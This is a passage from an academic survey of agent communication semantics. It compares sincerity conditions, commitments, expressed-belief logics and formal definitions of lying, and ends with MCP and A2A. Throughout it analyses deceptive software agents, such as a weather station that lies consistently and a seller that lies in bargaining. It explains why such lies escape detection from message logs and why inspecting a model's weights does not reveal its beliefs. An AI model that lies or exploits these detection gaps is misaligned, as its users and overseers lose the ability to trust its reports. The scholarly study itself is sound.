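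The defence is that violation and blame are decided separately. An observer first determines that the debtor has violated the commitment, and the context group then decides what to do about it. The marketplace can therefore excuse the merchant hit by a tsunami and punish the one holding out for more money. But to excuse a faulty sensor and punish a lie, the marketplace has to find out which occurred, so at the second stage it must still establish what the agent believed. It has to do this only after a proven breach, when an investigator can demand one station's logs for one morning. That is much easier than certifying in advance that every agent in the market is sincere in every state it can reach.

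The airport example also suits promises better than assertions. Someone who promises a ride undertakes to provide it, while someone who says it is raining may have no control over the weather and may know only what they can see through a window. Walton and Krabbe's notion of commitment is less strict about assertions. If asserting a claim commits the speaker to defend it or withdraw it, a station meets its commitment by producing its sensor log when challenged and retracting the report when travel-planner shows that the street is dry. Under Singh's truth commitment, these steps would not be enough, which is harsh on an honest speaker but suits a customer who has paid for accurate forecasts.

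A lie that happens to be true has the opposite result. Suppose a shower is falling that the station's sensor has missed, so its variable *rain* is 0, but the station reports rain anyway to spoil a rival's boat trip. The station has fulfilled its truth commitment, which is its only obligation under Fornara and Colombetti's definition of *inform*. Under Singh's definition, it has broken its commitment to sincerity, which he advised designers not to rely on in open systems.

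## The view that speakers answer for the beliefs they express

A commitment records what weather-station owes after it reports rain, and the travel firm needs this record when it wants a refund. But travel-planner may also want to predict what the station will do next. If it could assume that the station believes it is raining and wants to keep its greenhouse dry, it could expect the roof vents to close, but the commitment alone gives it no reason to expect this.

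*Combining mental attitudes and public facts in an ACL semantics* objects that commitments have no connection to the agents' reasoning, and that nobody has defined commitment clearly and unambiguously. The second objection has some merit, since Singh lets a debtor cancel a commitment and Fornara and Colombetti do not, but each of their definitions is clear enough to apply.

Bidding illustrates the first complaint. Suppose a manager announces a task and contractors bid for it under a protocol that sets no limits on price. Boella, Damiano and colleagues point out in *The Roles of Roles in Agent Communication Languages* that a contractor whose offer of 40 has just failed is very unlikely to ask for 50 next, because it does not expect the manager to accept a higher price. This prediction comes from what the parties want and believe.

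Two supporters of public definitions, Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis, had similar doubts. In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2011), they agreed with seven other researchers that the meaning of messages in open systems must be based on social concepts, not mental ones, but they suggested that social commitment was not enough by itself.

An intermediate position keeps the language of belief but applies it to what agents say in public. An expressed belief is one publicly attributed to an agent because of what it said, whatever it privately believes.

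### Putting a belief on the record

Searle observed that a liar expresses a belief without having it. Gaudou, Herzig and Longin (2006), in *Grounding and the expression of belief*, built a logic on this observation. They call a statement *grounded* for a group when the group has publicly expressed and accepted it. This differs from Wooldridge's grounded semantics, which defines words by program states.

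The central operator, G_K φ, means that φ is grounded for group K. When the group's only member is i, this is ordinary private belief, written here as B_i φ. When agent i informs agent j of φ in front of group K, the act is defined as follows, where Int means "intends".

```
inform(i, j, φ), in front of K
   Before:  ¬G_K B_i φ        ¬G_K ¬B_i φ
            ¬G_K B_j φ        ¬G_K ¬B_j φ
   After:   G_K B_i φ
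            G_K Int_i B_j φ
            G_K B_i ¬B_j φ
```

The effects are that agent i has publicly expressed a belief in φ, an intention that j should believe φ, and a belief that j does not believe it yet. The preconditions require that neither agent has already taken a public position on whether it believes φ. Anyone who has followed the conversation can check these conditions, whereas FIPA's concerned the sender's mind.

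But the seller who wants to restate an agreed price of $5 is no better off than under FIPA's definition. The seller has already expressed the belief that the price is $5, so the first precondition fails. A public relevance condition is easier to check but no less restrictive.

A group cannot ground both φ and ¬φ, and grounding does not imply private belief. For example, the proposition that it is raining can be grounded for weather-station and travel-planner even if one or both privately believe that the sky is clear. Gaudou and colleagues compare this to a group's official view, which its members may jointly accept even if none of them really believes it.

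The station's report grounds only the station's own belief that it is raining. "It is raining" is not grounded for the pair until travel-planner publicly accepts it too. The station cannot get around this by informing travel-planner that the two of them have already agreed. The members of a group always know what the group has and has not grounded, so a public position on whether they have agreed already exists, and one of the preconditions for informing fails.

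The logic also explains why "It is raining but I do not believe it" sounds wrong. A speaker who asserts the first half expresses a belief that it is raining. Asserting the second half expresses a belief that the speaker lacks this belief. Agents in this logic are right about their own beliefs, so that amounts to expressing the lack of it. The speaker has therefore expressed both having the belief and lacking it.

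Gaudou and colleagues also use their logic to formalize Walton and Krabbe's account of commitment. They define an assertion as a publicly expressed belief in φ, and a concession as a public position of not believing ¬φ. They then prove, for one of Walton and Krabbe's dialogue games, that a hearer who has neither conceded nor challenged an assertion will do one or the other next. This is the kind of prediction they found missing from commitments, but it covers only moves in a conversation and depends on the players following the rules of the game.

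### Beliefs held towards someone, or in a role

Nickles, Fischer and Weiss (2006) reached a similar position in *Communication Attitudes*, starting from the problem of describing agents whose internal states nobody can observe. They attribute *ostensible* beliefs and intentions to an agent based on its messages. Their operator specifies both the speaker and the audience.

```
Op(a, b, φ)                   a holds the ostensible belief φ facing b
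Op(a, b, φ) → ¬Op(a, b, ¬φ)   a's ostensible beliefs facing b are consistent
```

Gaudou and colleagues translate Op(a, b, φ) into their own logic as G_{a,b} B_a φ, and show that the second line then follows from their rules. An agent can have several public images, which may contradict one another, and Nickles and colleagues wanted to reason about these alongside its private mental states without mixing the two. They also proposed attaching trust to single statements, so that a customer could trust the station about rain but not about its prices. Nickles and the Toulouse group worked together on *A New Semantics for the FIPA Agent Communication Language based on Social Attitudes*. The paper uses the logic of grounding to give FIPA's language a semantics, which the paper calls "fully verifiable".

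Boella and colleagues consider an agent that tells one customer that anybody may use its web services and tells another that only holders of certain certificates may. FIPA's semantics cannot model such an agent because it gives each agent a single set of beliefs. Boella and colleagues therefore give the agent a separate set for each conversation, attached to the role it plays there. An *inform* message adds its content to that role's beliefs. In *ACL Semantics Between Social Commitments and Mental Attitudes* (2006), they count it as an advantage that designers can keep using the logics and software written for FIPA.

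For an agent x with role r, B(x:r, φ) means that x believes φ in that role, and B(x, φ) means that x itself believes φ. A separate rule links the two.

```
B(x:r, φ) ∧ sincere(x, r) → B(x, φ)
```

Observers may therefore assume that an agent is sincere in one role without assuming it in another. The seller that would accept $4 for its plums but claims a limit of $6 believes in its role as a seller that the limit is $6, while its own belief is that the limit is $4. This deals with Singh's objection about bargaining without removing sincerity from the language altogether.

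Distinguishing an agent from its role can also protect confidential information. Boella and colleagues describe a program that draws conclusions from police databases. Officers who are not assigned to a case are not allowed to see a suspect's personal details, so a filter keeps those details out of the beliefs the program expresses to them. The program does not lie when it leaves out some of what it believes.

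### One station and two customers

Suppose weather-station (w) tells travel-planner (t) that it is raining at the harbour, and at the same moment tells a ferry company's agent (f) that it is not. If these conversations are private, two statements hold, where φ means "it is raining at the harbour".

```
G_{w,t} B_w φ
G_{w,f} B_w ¬φ
```

This is not a contradiction in the logic, because its consistency rule compares only what is grounded for the same group. The result is different if all three agents are in one conversation, as a group K.

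```
1.  G_K B_w φ          w informs t and f that it is raining
2.  G_K ¬B_w ¬φ        from 1, since beliefs are consistent
3.  ¬G_K ¬B_w ¬φ       required before w may inform them of ¬φ
```

Lines 2 and 3 conflict, so the station is not allowed to send the second message. If it does, an observer can prove the breach by pointing to the two messages, without any information about the variable *rain*.

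The two customers can still discover the private version if they compare messages. They would then know that the station was insincere with at least one of them, but not which one.

In an example from Gaudou and colleagues, agent 0 privately believes that agent 2 is smart, but tells agent 1 in confidence that agent 2 is not. Agent 2 then joins them, and agent 0 tells them both that agent 2 is smart. Agent 1 has every reason to be suspicious, yet the two statements are consistent in the logic, because agent 0 expressed one belief to a group of two and the other to a group of three. The logic represents what an agent has expressed to each group, but listeners must decide for themselves what to conclude from the difference.

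Now suppose the station tells both customers that it is raining while its variable *rain* is 0, and repeats the story whenever anyone asks.

| What weather-station does | Contradiction in the logic | Sincere? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports rain to one customer and dry weather to the other, in private | None | With one customer at most |
| Reports rain and then dry weather in one shared conversation | Yes | In one report at most |
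| Reports rain to everybody while *rain* is 0 | None | No |
| Reports rain to everybody while *rain* is 1 | None | Yes |

The messages in the last two rows are identical, and so are the beliefs they express, so no one can distinguish the consistent liar from the honest station using the conversation alone.

### How much the public record can do

Expressed belief avoids the verification objection because observers can compute it from the messages alone. They do not need the station's code or a rule for finding beliefs in it, and two inspectors with the same complete transcript should reach the same answer.

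They do need the same transcript. Gaudou and colleagues assume that every member of a group perceives each message completely and correctly. Chopra and Singh study commitments in networks where messages can cross in transit. There, a customer may infer that a merchant has a commitment while the merchant infers that it has none. Agents could disagree in the same way about which beliefs have been expressed.

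An honest agent also needs a way to correct its earlier reports. If a station reports rain at the harbour and then finds that its sensor was stuck, it has to issue a correction, but the definition of *inform* above makes that correction a contradiction. Gaudou and colleagues left belief revision to future work. Nickles and colleagues made ostensible beliefs revisable from the start, which better suits a language for honest but fallible agents.

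Holders of this view also have an answer to the harder case of the consistent liar. Gaudou and colleagues write that members of a group may privately think a speaker has lied, but "they cannot deny that he has incurred a commitment". Boella and colleagues add that a liar must carry on the conversation consistently with the lie, whatever it really believes. They expect an agent to act as if the beliefs of its role were its own, and allow others to blame or sanction it if it does not. If that expectation extends to the greenhouse, a station that has reported rain must close its vents or explain why they are open.

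Holding speakers answerable for the beliefs they express gives them more reason not to lie, but it doesn't make lies detectable. The deterrent can be strong for a station that deals with the same customers every day and whose greenhouse they can see. It is almost absent for a seller that makes one false statement to a stranger and disappears, the kind of case that originally worried FIPA's critics.

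The promised gain in prediction has the same limit. An expressed belief is a good guide to what an agent will say next, because both liars and honest agents want to avoid contradicting themselves in public. But it predicts what the agent will do only if the agent is sincere or has reason to appear sincere, so a lying station will leave its vents open if nobody is watching.

The travel firm that cancelled its boat trip may be worse off under the logic of grounding than under Singh's truth commitment, which made the station's false report a breach. In the logic of grounding, the station has expressed a belief that turned out to be false, and no rule makes that a violation. Compensating firms for false reports would require adding a commitment to truth.

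### Putting the private belief back

The logic of grounding can at least describe a lie. If the station reports rain to group K while believing the sky is clear, then G_K B_w φ and B_w ¬φ are both true. Formal accounts of lying focus on the second formula, the speaker's actual belief, which the public record omits. They take that belief as given and offer no way to discover it from outside.

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, use the operator C_ab σ for "a communicates σ to b" and I_a for what a intends. Herzig also helped design the logic of grounding.

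```
sincere:   C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ
lie:       C_ab σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ I_a B_b σ
bullshit:  C_ab σ ∧ ¬B_a σ ∧ ¬B_a ¬σ
```

The term "bullshit" comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt and covers speakers who have no belief either way, such as a financial consultant, paid by the hour, who recommends shares without knowing whether they are a good investment. A station that reports rain when its sensor has sent no reading is also bullshitting. FIPA's condition B_i φ rules out both lies and bullshit, but only a liar believes the opposite of what it says. Sakama and colleagues prove that whenever a speaker communicates something and intends the hearer to believe it, the act falls into exactly one of these categories.

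Under these definitions, the station cannot have lied to both customers, because it would have to believe both φ and ¬φ. Either it was sincere with one customer and insincere with the other, or it had no belief about the weather and was bullshitting them both.

Sakama and colleagues first define a lie as requiring that the speaker intend the hearer to believe the statement. This excludes an example they take from the philosopher James Mahon, in which a crime boss tells an undercover FBI agent that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss knows who the agent is, and so cannot intend the agent to believe this, but wants the agent to believe that the boss believes it. To count this as a lie, they offer a second definition, which replaces I_a B_b σ with I_a B_b B_a σ. Smith and Cohen had given assertion the same kind of goal.

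In *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, van Ditmarsch (2011) leaves out intention and distinguishes the same three states of belief, using "bluffing" for when the speaker is uncertain. He focuses on how a lie affects the hearer. A hearer who already believes the opposite may reject the message, revise their beliefs to fit it, or accept it and end up with inconsistent beliefs. Van Ditmarsch gives a logic for each of these responses, whereas FIPA's Property 5 did not let the hearer choose among them.

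A lie can also become true because somebody believed it. In an example from van Ditmarsch, Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3. Each knows only their own number and that the two are consecutive whole numbers, 0 or higher. Anne truthfully says that she does not know Bill's number, which shows that she does not have 0. Bill then says that he knows hers. He is lying, but the statement would be true if he had 1, so Anne concludes that he has 1 and says, honestly but wrongly, that she knows his number. If she had 4, she could not have believed him, so Bill now works out that she has 2. In *True Lies*, Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang (2016) study statements of this kind, which are false until someone announces them. An inspector who read Bill's beliefs after the conversation would find that he does know Anne's number, and could catch the lie only by checking what he believed when he spoke.

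## What an inspector can establish from code, logs or single messages

To detect an insincere message, an inspector would need a record of what the sender believed when sending it. Wooldridge assumes the inspector has each agent's program, while Singh assumes the inspector sees only what agents say and do. This difference in access explains some of their disagreement about what an inspector can verify.

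### Proving compliance, detecting breaches and testing the rules

In the framework of Guerin and Pitt's *Verification and Compliance Testing* (2003), what an inspector can verify depends on how the language defines its messages and on whether the inspector has access to the agents' internals, their observable behaviour or only the rules they should follow. Guerin and Pitt distinguish between proving in advance that an agent will always comply, detecting breaches while it runs, and proving properties of the protocol itself.

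An inspector who wants to prove in advance that an agent will meet the sincerity conditions needs the agent's program, a description of its surroundings, and conditions that refer to something in the program. The proof must cover every possible run. This task is Wooldridge's formal verification problem, and the model checker that he and his colleagues used with MABLE solves small instances of it.

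To detect breaches, an inspector needs both a record of behaviour and conditions that an observer can evaluate. Venkatraman and Singh, in *Verifying Compliance with Commitment Protocols*, adapted model checking to this task. Their checker tests whether the rules hold for one run, using the messages an observer has seen so far instead of the program an ordinary model checker would need. Vendors can therefore keep their designs secret. But as with any record of behaviour, a good run doesn't prove that the agents are sound.

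An inspector can prove properties of a protocol from its rules alone. *Semantics and Verification of Information-Based Protocols* (Singh, 2012) describes a protocol in which a buyer can cancel an order and the seller can send the goods. Either message fixes the outcome of the order. If the messages cross in transit, the same order is both cancelled and fulfilled, although both agents have followed the rules. In another faulty protocol, the seller has no message for passing the buyer's address to the shipper, so a buyer who accepts a quote can never receive the goods. Singh's software finds such faults before anyone has written an agent.

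This kind of proof can show that the protocol's designer is to blame for a failed sale, but not whether a particular seller follows the rules. It also has no bearing on sincerity, because Singh's proofs use only an agent's local state, which comes from the messages it has sent and received. He distinguishes this from the agent's internal state, which no other agent can see.

### Three kinds of access and three kinds of condition

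The table covers the first two tasks, which concern particular agents. Each cell shows what an inspector can establish about the kind of condition in its column, using the evidence in its row.

| | Private belief | Program state | Public commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program text | Sincerity of some programs, given a rule for identifying beliefs | Compliance of many programs, in every run | Compliance, as far as the program controls the outcome |
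| Full message log | That one of two contradictory messages was insincere | Little, because different states can produce the same message | Breach or fulfilment, if the terms are definite and the facts are available |
| One party's messages | The same, but only for contradictions this party received | Little, for the same reason | Breach or fulfilment of what others owe this party, unless it depends on messages to someone else |

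An inspector who has the program text can check a condition on program states by following the code, for example to confirm that the station reports rain only when *rain* is 1. No single procedure works for every program, and some programs are too large to search. Checking a condition on belief has the same limits and also requires a rule for identifying beliefs, which MABLE has and FIPA ACL lacks. In his account of social semantics, Singh argued that, under the theories of the time, even someone who knew exactly how an agent was built could not uniquely determine its beliefs.

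For many commitments, an inspector cannot tell from the program text whether the agent complied. A seller's code may show that the agent always instructs a haulier once the buyer has paid, but not that the lorry arrives. The code also specifies how the agent would respond to each possible input, but doesn't record which inputs it actually received. To find out whether the seller broke a particular promise, an inspector needs a record of events.

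A full message log provides much of that record but reveals little about what happened inside an agent. On a rainy morning, a weather station that reads its sensor and one that reports rain at 08:00 every day can send identical messages from different program states. The main exception is Wooldridge's definition of knowledge. Under that definition a false report is always a breach, so the recipient doesn't need anyone else's messages to prove the breach.

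A message log helps an inspector judge whether a sender believes what it says only if the sender contradicts itself, as when a station gives two customers opposite reports at the same moment. An inspector who has both messages can detect the contradiction, but a customer who sees only one cannot. If the station lies consistently, an inspector can't detect the lie even from the full log.

### Promises that a log can never refute

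Even a full log does not make every commitment checkable. Suppose a seller promises a buyer 50 boxes of plums without giving a date. If a month or even ten years pass without a delivery, the seller has not broken the promise, because it could still deliver later. In temporal logic, the promise has the form F p, meaning that p (here, the delivery) happens now or at some later time. Any finite log without a delivery could continue with one, so the log alone can never show that the promise was broken. The buyer would have to show that delivery had become impossible, as when a seller promises a particular painting and it burns.

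*Resolving Commitments Among Autonomous Agents* (Mallya, Yolum and Singh, 2003) therefore attaches a time interval to the condition of a commitment, and distinguishes conditions that must hold at some moment in the interval from those that must hold throughout it. A new commitment is neither satisfied nor breached, and once it becomes either, it stays that way. The table applies this to deliveries and to another of the paper's examples, a company that commits to keeping a network connection working.

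| Commitment | When a log can show that the debtor kept it | When a log can show that the debtor broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the plums at some time | On delivery | Never, while delivery is still possible |
| Deliver the plums by Friday at 12:00 | On delivery | After 12:00 on Friday |
| Keep the connection working on Monday from 09:00 to 17:00 | After 17:00 on Monday | At the first failure |
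| Keep the connection working for ever | Never | At the first failure |

Dates can still be badly chosen. Mallya and colleagues describe a hotel coupon that expires today but is valid only for a stay during a later spring offer. Anyone who compares the two dates can see that the coupon is worthless. They also describe a car rental company that guarantees its car for two days and promises a replacement if it breaks down. A customer who rents the car on a Friday, just before the company closes for the weekend, cannot make a claim until the guarantee has expired.

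*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) presents a language that translates commitments into database queries, so an inspector can find which commitments have been violated by a given time. In one example, a merchant quotes a price and commits to ship within five days of payment, provided the customer pays at least 90% of the total within ten days of the quote. For 50 boxes of plums at $5 each, 90% of the total is $225. If the merchant sends the quote on 1 June and the customer pays $225 on 8 June, the merchant must ship before 13 June. If the merchant has not shipped by then, a query for violations will return this commitment.

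If the merchant leaves out the five-day limit, Cupid sets the deadline at infinity, and no query will ever find a violation. A deadline that depends on another event can fail in the same way. Suppose the merchant promises to ship within five days of confirming that the plums are in stock. Under Cupid's rules, the deadline doesn't exist until the merchant sends the confirmation, so a merchant that never sends one never breaks the promise. Chopra and Singh therefore restrict how a commitment can be written. Any commitment that meets their restrictions is "finitely violable", meaning that a failure to perform it counts as a violation at some finite time.

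The inspector also needs the facts. A merchant's message that it has shipped the plums does not prove that it has, so someone must check the warehouse or ask the customer. An inspector can check a report of rain at the harbour at 08:00 against other weather stations. But if a seller says that nobody sprayed the plums last spring, the evidence may be gone by the time a buyer asks. When the fact is the speaker's own state of mind, as in Singh's commitment to sincerity, checking the commitment is exactly as hard as checking the belief.

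### What one party can see

An agent wronged by a broken commitment often already has the evidence in its own messages. Venkatraman and Singh designed their rules so that a creditor always sees every message that creates, ends or transfers a commitment owed to it. For example, a debtor that delegates its commitment must notify the creditor as well as the new debtor. Venkatraman and Singh prove that checking an agent's own messages then gives the same verdict as checking the complete log, provided that the agent can see every commitment relevant to the rule.

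Their fish market example shows how this condition can fail. An auctioneer announces a price for a bucket of fish, and each bidder says yes or no. If exactly one bidder says yes, the auctioneer must sell at that price. The auctioneer raises the price if several say yes and lowers it if nobody does. When a bidder says yes, receives the fish and refuses to pay, the auctioneer can prove the breach. But a bidder who says yes and receives no fish ordinarily cannot tell whether the auctioneer has cheated, because another bidder may also have said yes, which would release the auctioneer from its commitment. The bidders can find out by pooling their messages, and in a market where everyone shouts, so can anyone who hears all the bids.

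To combine their records, the bidders must know which messages came first, even if their computers' clocks disagree. Venkatraman and Singh attach a list of numbers to each message, with one number for each agent. Each number counts the steps the sender knows that agent has taken. These are the lists from part of their sample run, in the order auctioneer, first bidder, second bidder.

```
first bidder refuses at 50         [1, 2, 0]
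second bidder refuses at 50        [2, 0, 2]
auctioneer lowers the price to 40  [5, 2, 2]
```

Every number in the last list is at least as high as the corresponding number in each of the other two, and some are higher, so the auctioneer lowered the price after both refusals. An inspector cannot tell from the lists which bidder refused first, because each refusal's list contains a number higher than its counterpart in the other, but that order does not matter for this rule.

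The lists show the order of messages but not how much time passed between them, so checking a rule with a deadline also requires clocks that the parties trust. The method assumes that every message arrives and that nobody forges a list, which are strong assumptions when the parties suspect one another of cheating. Venkatraman and Singh suggest that the marketplace could require certified logs before it penalizes anyone.

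### The same price for every buyer

In 1998 Singh proposed that a market could require a seller to give different buyers the same quote within a specified period. He described this as a form of sincerity, but an inspector can apply the rule without knowing what the seller believes. Suppose the period is one hour, and a seller sends these quotes for identical boxes of plums.

| Time | Recipient | Price |
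|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | Buyer A | $5 |
| 09:20 | Buyer B | $6 |
| 10:30 | Buyer C | $7 |

An observer who sees all the messages can prove a breach as soon as the seller quotes $6, because the seller quoted $5 only 15 minutes earlier. The $7 quote is not another breach, because it came 70 minutes after the $6 quote. The rule is a prohibition, so the observer can prove a breach from the log without waiting for a deadline.

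Buyer A sees only the $5 quote, and nothing about it looks wrong. Asking again won't help if the seller repeats the price. The rule protects buyer A, but the evidence of a breach is in a message to buyer B, as in the fish market. The buyers could compare quotes, but they may be competitors who want to keep their prices secret. Buyer B might also invent a $4 quote to pressure the seller, so the messages would need signatures that buyers cannot forge. Buyer A could instead send a second agent under another name and compare the prices itself.

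A marketplace could enforce the rule much more easily by sending every quote through its own server. Venkatraman and Singh avoided a central message router because it would sacrifice many of the advantages of a distributed system. In a market where equal prices matter, a complete log might be worth that loss.

The rule captures only a small part of ordinary sincerity. A seller that would accept $4 complies if it quotes every buyer $6 and tells them all that it cannot go lower, even though this is a lie. A seller that quotes everyone $5 and doesn't intend to deliver also complies, although a delivery deadline would eventually expose its failure to deliver.

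Honest sellers can also break the rule. A seller that offers a regular customer $5 and a stranger $6, and would honour both offers, has not misled anyone. Nor has a seller that raises its price because hail has just destroyed half its crop. A market may have good reasons to forbid both practices, but it would be enforcing equal treatment or stable prices rather than sincerity.

The rule comes closer to testing sincerity when a quote reports a fact. If a stockbroker tells two clients different prices for the same last trade, at least one report is false, though the broker may have made a mistake. The period also has to be short enough that the fact could not have changed between the two reports, and an hour would be far too long for a busy stock.

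The rule prevents a seller from telling each buyer whatever suits it at that moment. It covers this one kind of deceit well because all the evidence is in the messages. Singh did not rule out protocols that require sincerity directly, but said such a protocol must also supply criteria for evaluating an agent's beliefs.

### Disagreements that remain when access is the same

Some of the dispute disappears when both sides consider an inspector with the same access. Singh's claim that nobody can determine compliance under a mentalist semantics is false if the inspector has the complete code of a small MABLE system. But Wooldridge's method needs a program to check, so Singh is right that nobody can verify sincerity in general when the inspector has only the messages of agents from rival firms. Mentalists and supporters of commitments can accept both results.

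A supporter of FIPA's definition has to supply a rule for what counts as a belief, however much of an agent the inspector can see. Developers who have a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, also need such a rule.

The two sides also disagree about what should count as a breach. Suppose the travel firm obtains the station's code, its internal records and every message it sent, and everyone agrees that the station believed its false report because a sensor had stuck. The station met FIPA's sincerity condition but, under Singh's definition, broke its commitment that the report was true. Further inspection could not resolve this, because the parties already agree on the facts. The market's rules have to specify whether the station or its customer bears the loss from an honest mistake.

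## What the standards and later agent protocols did about sincerity

Few builders of agent systems implemented FIPA's definitions, so few had to decide who bears the loss from an honest mistake. The builders' experience is the best evidence on whether working systems need a semantics of sincerity.

### What FIPA tested instead

FIPA's December 2002 standard promised further work on conformance testing. FIPA had already tested whether different agent platforms, the software that runs agents and carries their messages, could work together. *Specifying Protocols for Multi-Agent Systems Interaction* (Poslad, 2007) describes trials of three platforms, JADE, FIPA-OS and ZEUS, at FIPA meetings in 1999 and 2001. The platforms' core functions could work together after only minor changes. According to FIPA's *Standard Status* (2001), a specification became a standard only after developers had successfully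 implemented it on more than one platform.

Trials like these show that an agent on one platform can find an agent on another and read its messages. Weather-station could pass them even if it reported rain when its variable *rain* was 0. Poslad thought this suited developers, who cared more about whether the application did what they expected than about whether anyone could verify their agents against a theory.

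FIPA's later programme did not obviously include the promised work. FIPA's *Inform!* (2004), a newsletter, lists five active technical committees, on ad hoc networks, modelling, methodology, security and semantics. The semantics committee came closest, as it planned to set requirements for exchanging meaning between agents and to build a working model that met them. FIPA joined the IEEE Computer Society in June 2005, and by 2007 its working groups dealt with web services, communication with people, mobile agents and small devices. Its home page, with a 2022 copyright date, describes the organisation as "currently not active". None of these accounts mentions a test of conformance to the formal model, so FIPA seems never to have produced one.

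FIPA considered replacing its definitions based on belief and intention. In about 2001 it asked for proposals based on publicly accessible facts instead of agents' mental states, and Andrew Jones and Marco Colombetti responded. Jones proposed defining messages by public conventions. In their part of the joint paper by Chopra and colleagues, Jones and Artikis recall that some leading FIPA members were enthusiastic, and that engineers were said to design agents in much this way already. FIPA did not pursue the idea and kept its existing definitions.

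### Message types without the logic

JADE, a toolkit for writing agents in Java, outlasted the other open-source platforms of its generation. It provides FIPA's message types but does not implement their formal semantics, so a programmer can send an *inform* from a JADE agent that has no beliefs in FIPA's sense. Chopra and colleagues presume that JADE omits the semantics because a mentalist semantics is hard to implement in practice.

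Louis and Martinez reported in 2004 that they had written an add-on for JADE that processed messages according to part of FIPA's logic. As Poslad describes it, the add-on turned each incoming message into statements about beliefs and applied rules that could change what the receiving agent believed. A general reasoning engine for FIPA's kind of logic would have been the natural tool, but few were publicly available. The add-on handled beliefs and left intentions for later. It could help an agent act on a message as FIPA intended, but a buyer who received an *inform* would still not know whether the seller's agent used the add-on or believed what it said.

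Most developers let the conversation determine what a message meant, much as Pitt and Mamdani had proposed. This was easier because the programmer could write code for each reply the protocol allowed, without needing a formula about the sender's intentions.

FACTS, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2000, gave early evidence that the names of FIPA's message types were useful to programmers even where the definitions were not. The team that built its travel application found the message types intuitive and sufficient in most cases. The broadcasting team reported that ordinary application developers found the model of private beliefs and intentions complex and often could not tell an intention from a desire in their own code.

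### KQML's dialects

KQML had no organisation to approve changes, and it split into dialects. In 1999 Labrou and colleagues reported that implementations generally could not work together. One version, used at Stanford to combine information from several databases, fixed the content language, which removed KQML's separation between a message's type and its content. Other versions differed in minor syntax or in how they named agents, and every project built its own services for finding agents and confirming who they were.

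Labrou and colleagues blamed the split mainly on a lack of motivation, rather than on the lack of agreed meanings. Research groups gained nothing from making their agents work with another group's agents, and the freedom to vary the language let them experiment. In *History, State of the Art and Challenges for Agent Communication Languages*, Labrou and Finin trace much of the incompatibility to conventions outside the formal semantics. "Using KQML" had come to mean using the available software, which could read a KQML message and queue it for delivery. Whoever wrote the application had to make it respect the message's meaning.

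Although Labrou and Finin had written KQML's formal semantics, they called semantics the least important concern in building an agent system. With Peng, they argued that programmers would be far more disappointed by the lack of standard ways to name, register, authenticate and find agents than by the lack of a verifiable semantics.

However, they thought semantics mattered less than it seemed only as long as nobody could define or identify conformance, and they feared that nobody ever would. Developers who cannot yet connect their agents to a stranger's have no reason to worry that the stranger will lie, and will reasonably work on the connection first. We can therefore infer little from their priorities about what they would need once the connection worked.

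### What nine researchers agreed on in 2013

In May 2009 Chopra and eight colleagues began exchanging short position statements and replies, which became a joint paper completed in 2011 and published in 2013. They agreed that a semantics for open systems must rest on social concepts, that FIPA's semantics was unsuitable for specifying protocols in such systems, and that commitment was an important concept for defining messages. Singh remarked that these views had once been heresy but were now unremarkable.

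No author defended mentalist semantics. The group included Singh, Fornara, Colombetti and other supporters of public definitions, but nobody who had designed the semantics of KQML or FIPA ACL. The paper is good evidence that specialist opinion had shifted, but weaker evidence that the mentalists had no replies left.

Jamal Bentahar came closest to dissent. He accepted a public semantics but argued that a theory of communication must also explain how agents decide what to say, and that beliefs, desires and intentions still had an important role there. Singh replied that this mixed the public language with private strategy, a confusion he blamed for the problems with KQML and FIPA. The two positions are compatible if a designer separates choosing a message from defining its meaning. For example, a seller's agent can use its beliefs about a buyer to choose an offer, while the market's rules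 define the offer by what it obliges the seller to do.

Frank Dignum objected that defining messages by commitments only moves the problem, because the definition doesn't specify how a commitment affects what an agent does. Amit Chopra answered that it doesn't have to, because a commitment records what others may expect, and whether the agent meets it depends on the agent's own design. This is a good answer for identifying breaches, but a customer who wants to know whether an order will arrive needs something more, such as the seller's track record or a penalty large enough to deter a breach.

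Jones and Artikis doubted that asserting something creates an obligation. They agreed that an assertion *ought* to be true, but only in the sense that meat ought to be ready after 90 minutes in the oven, because that is how things normally turn out. On this view, a report of rain indicates rain when everything works as it should. If a sensor sticks, the signal is defective, but the station has not broken an obligation. This account fits honest mistakes better than Singh's truth commitment does, but it gives the travel firm no claim to compensation unless the market adds one.

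They also recommended studying animal signals. Biologists can study why a false alarm call does or doesn't benefit the caller without deciding whether the animal has intentions, because the call helps or harms the caller just as much either way. Someone applying this approach to software would ask what the station gains by misreporting, rather than whether it believes its report.

Singh drew the most radical conclusion about standards, urging researchers to stop looking for a universal set of message types because the meaning of a message, such as a price quote, depends on the community that uses it. He added that programmers using existing languages are tempted to use a single type, such as *inform* or *tell*, for every message. He wanted communities to deliberately create dialects, which had arisen by accident in KQML, by defining their own messages in terms of their effects on commitments.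 A common procedure would govern how communities add to or adapt these definitions.

The nine researchers wrote that their field's ideas had had a "somewhat muted" impact on practice, and that tools for running systems based on commitments were conspicuously absent. Companies that linked their business processes still described them as sequences of messages, without stating what the messages meant in business terms. Programmers had adopted neither FIPA's formulas nor the commitment-based alternative.

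### Protocols for agents built on language models

New protocols appeared after companies began to build agents on language models. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect these agents to tools and data sources. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which lets one agent give tasks to another. The table compares the June 2025 version of MCP with version 0.3 of A2A, from July 2025.

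| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a message | The message names an operation, such as calling a tool, and the protocol fixes the form of the reply | The message is marked as coming from the user or the agent, and the agent reports the state of the task, such as working, completed or rejected |
| Claims about abilities | Clients should not trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless they trust the server | Each agent publishes a card that describes its skills, and can sign it |
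| Identity | Optional authorisation for servers reached over the web | Standard web methods of authentication, which the card lists |
| Logging | Clients should log their use of tools | The documentation recommends logging tasks and other significant events |

Neither version requires a sender to believe what it sends. Suppose weather-station offers its readings as an MCP tool, and travel-planner calls the tool and receives the text "raining". If the station has declared a format for its results, travel-planner can check that the reply matches it, much as a KQML program could check that the brackets balanced. The reply can also carry an error flag. But the station doesn't violate the protocol by sending "raining" when its own variable holds a different value.

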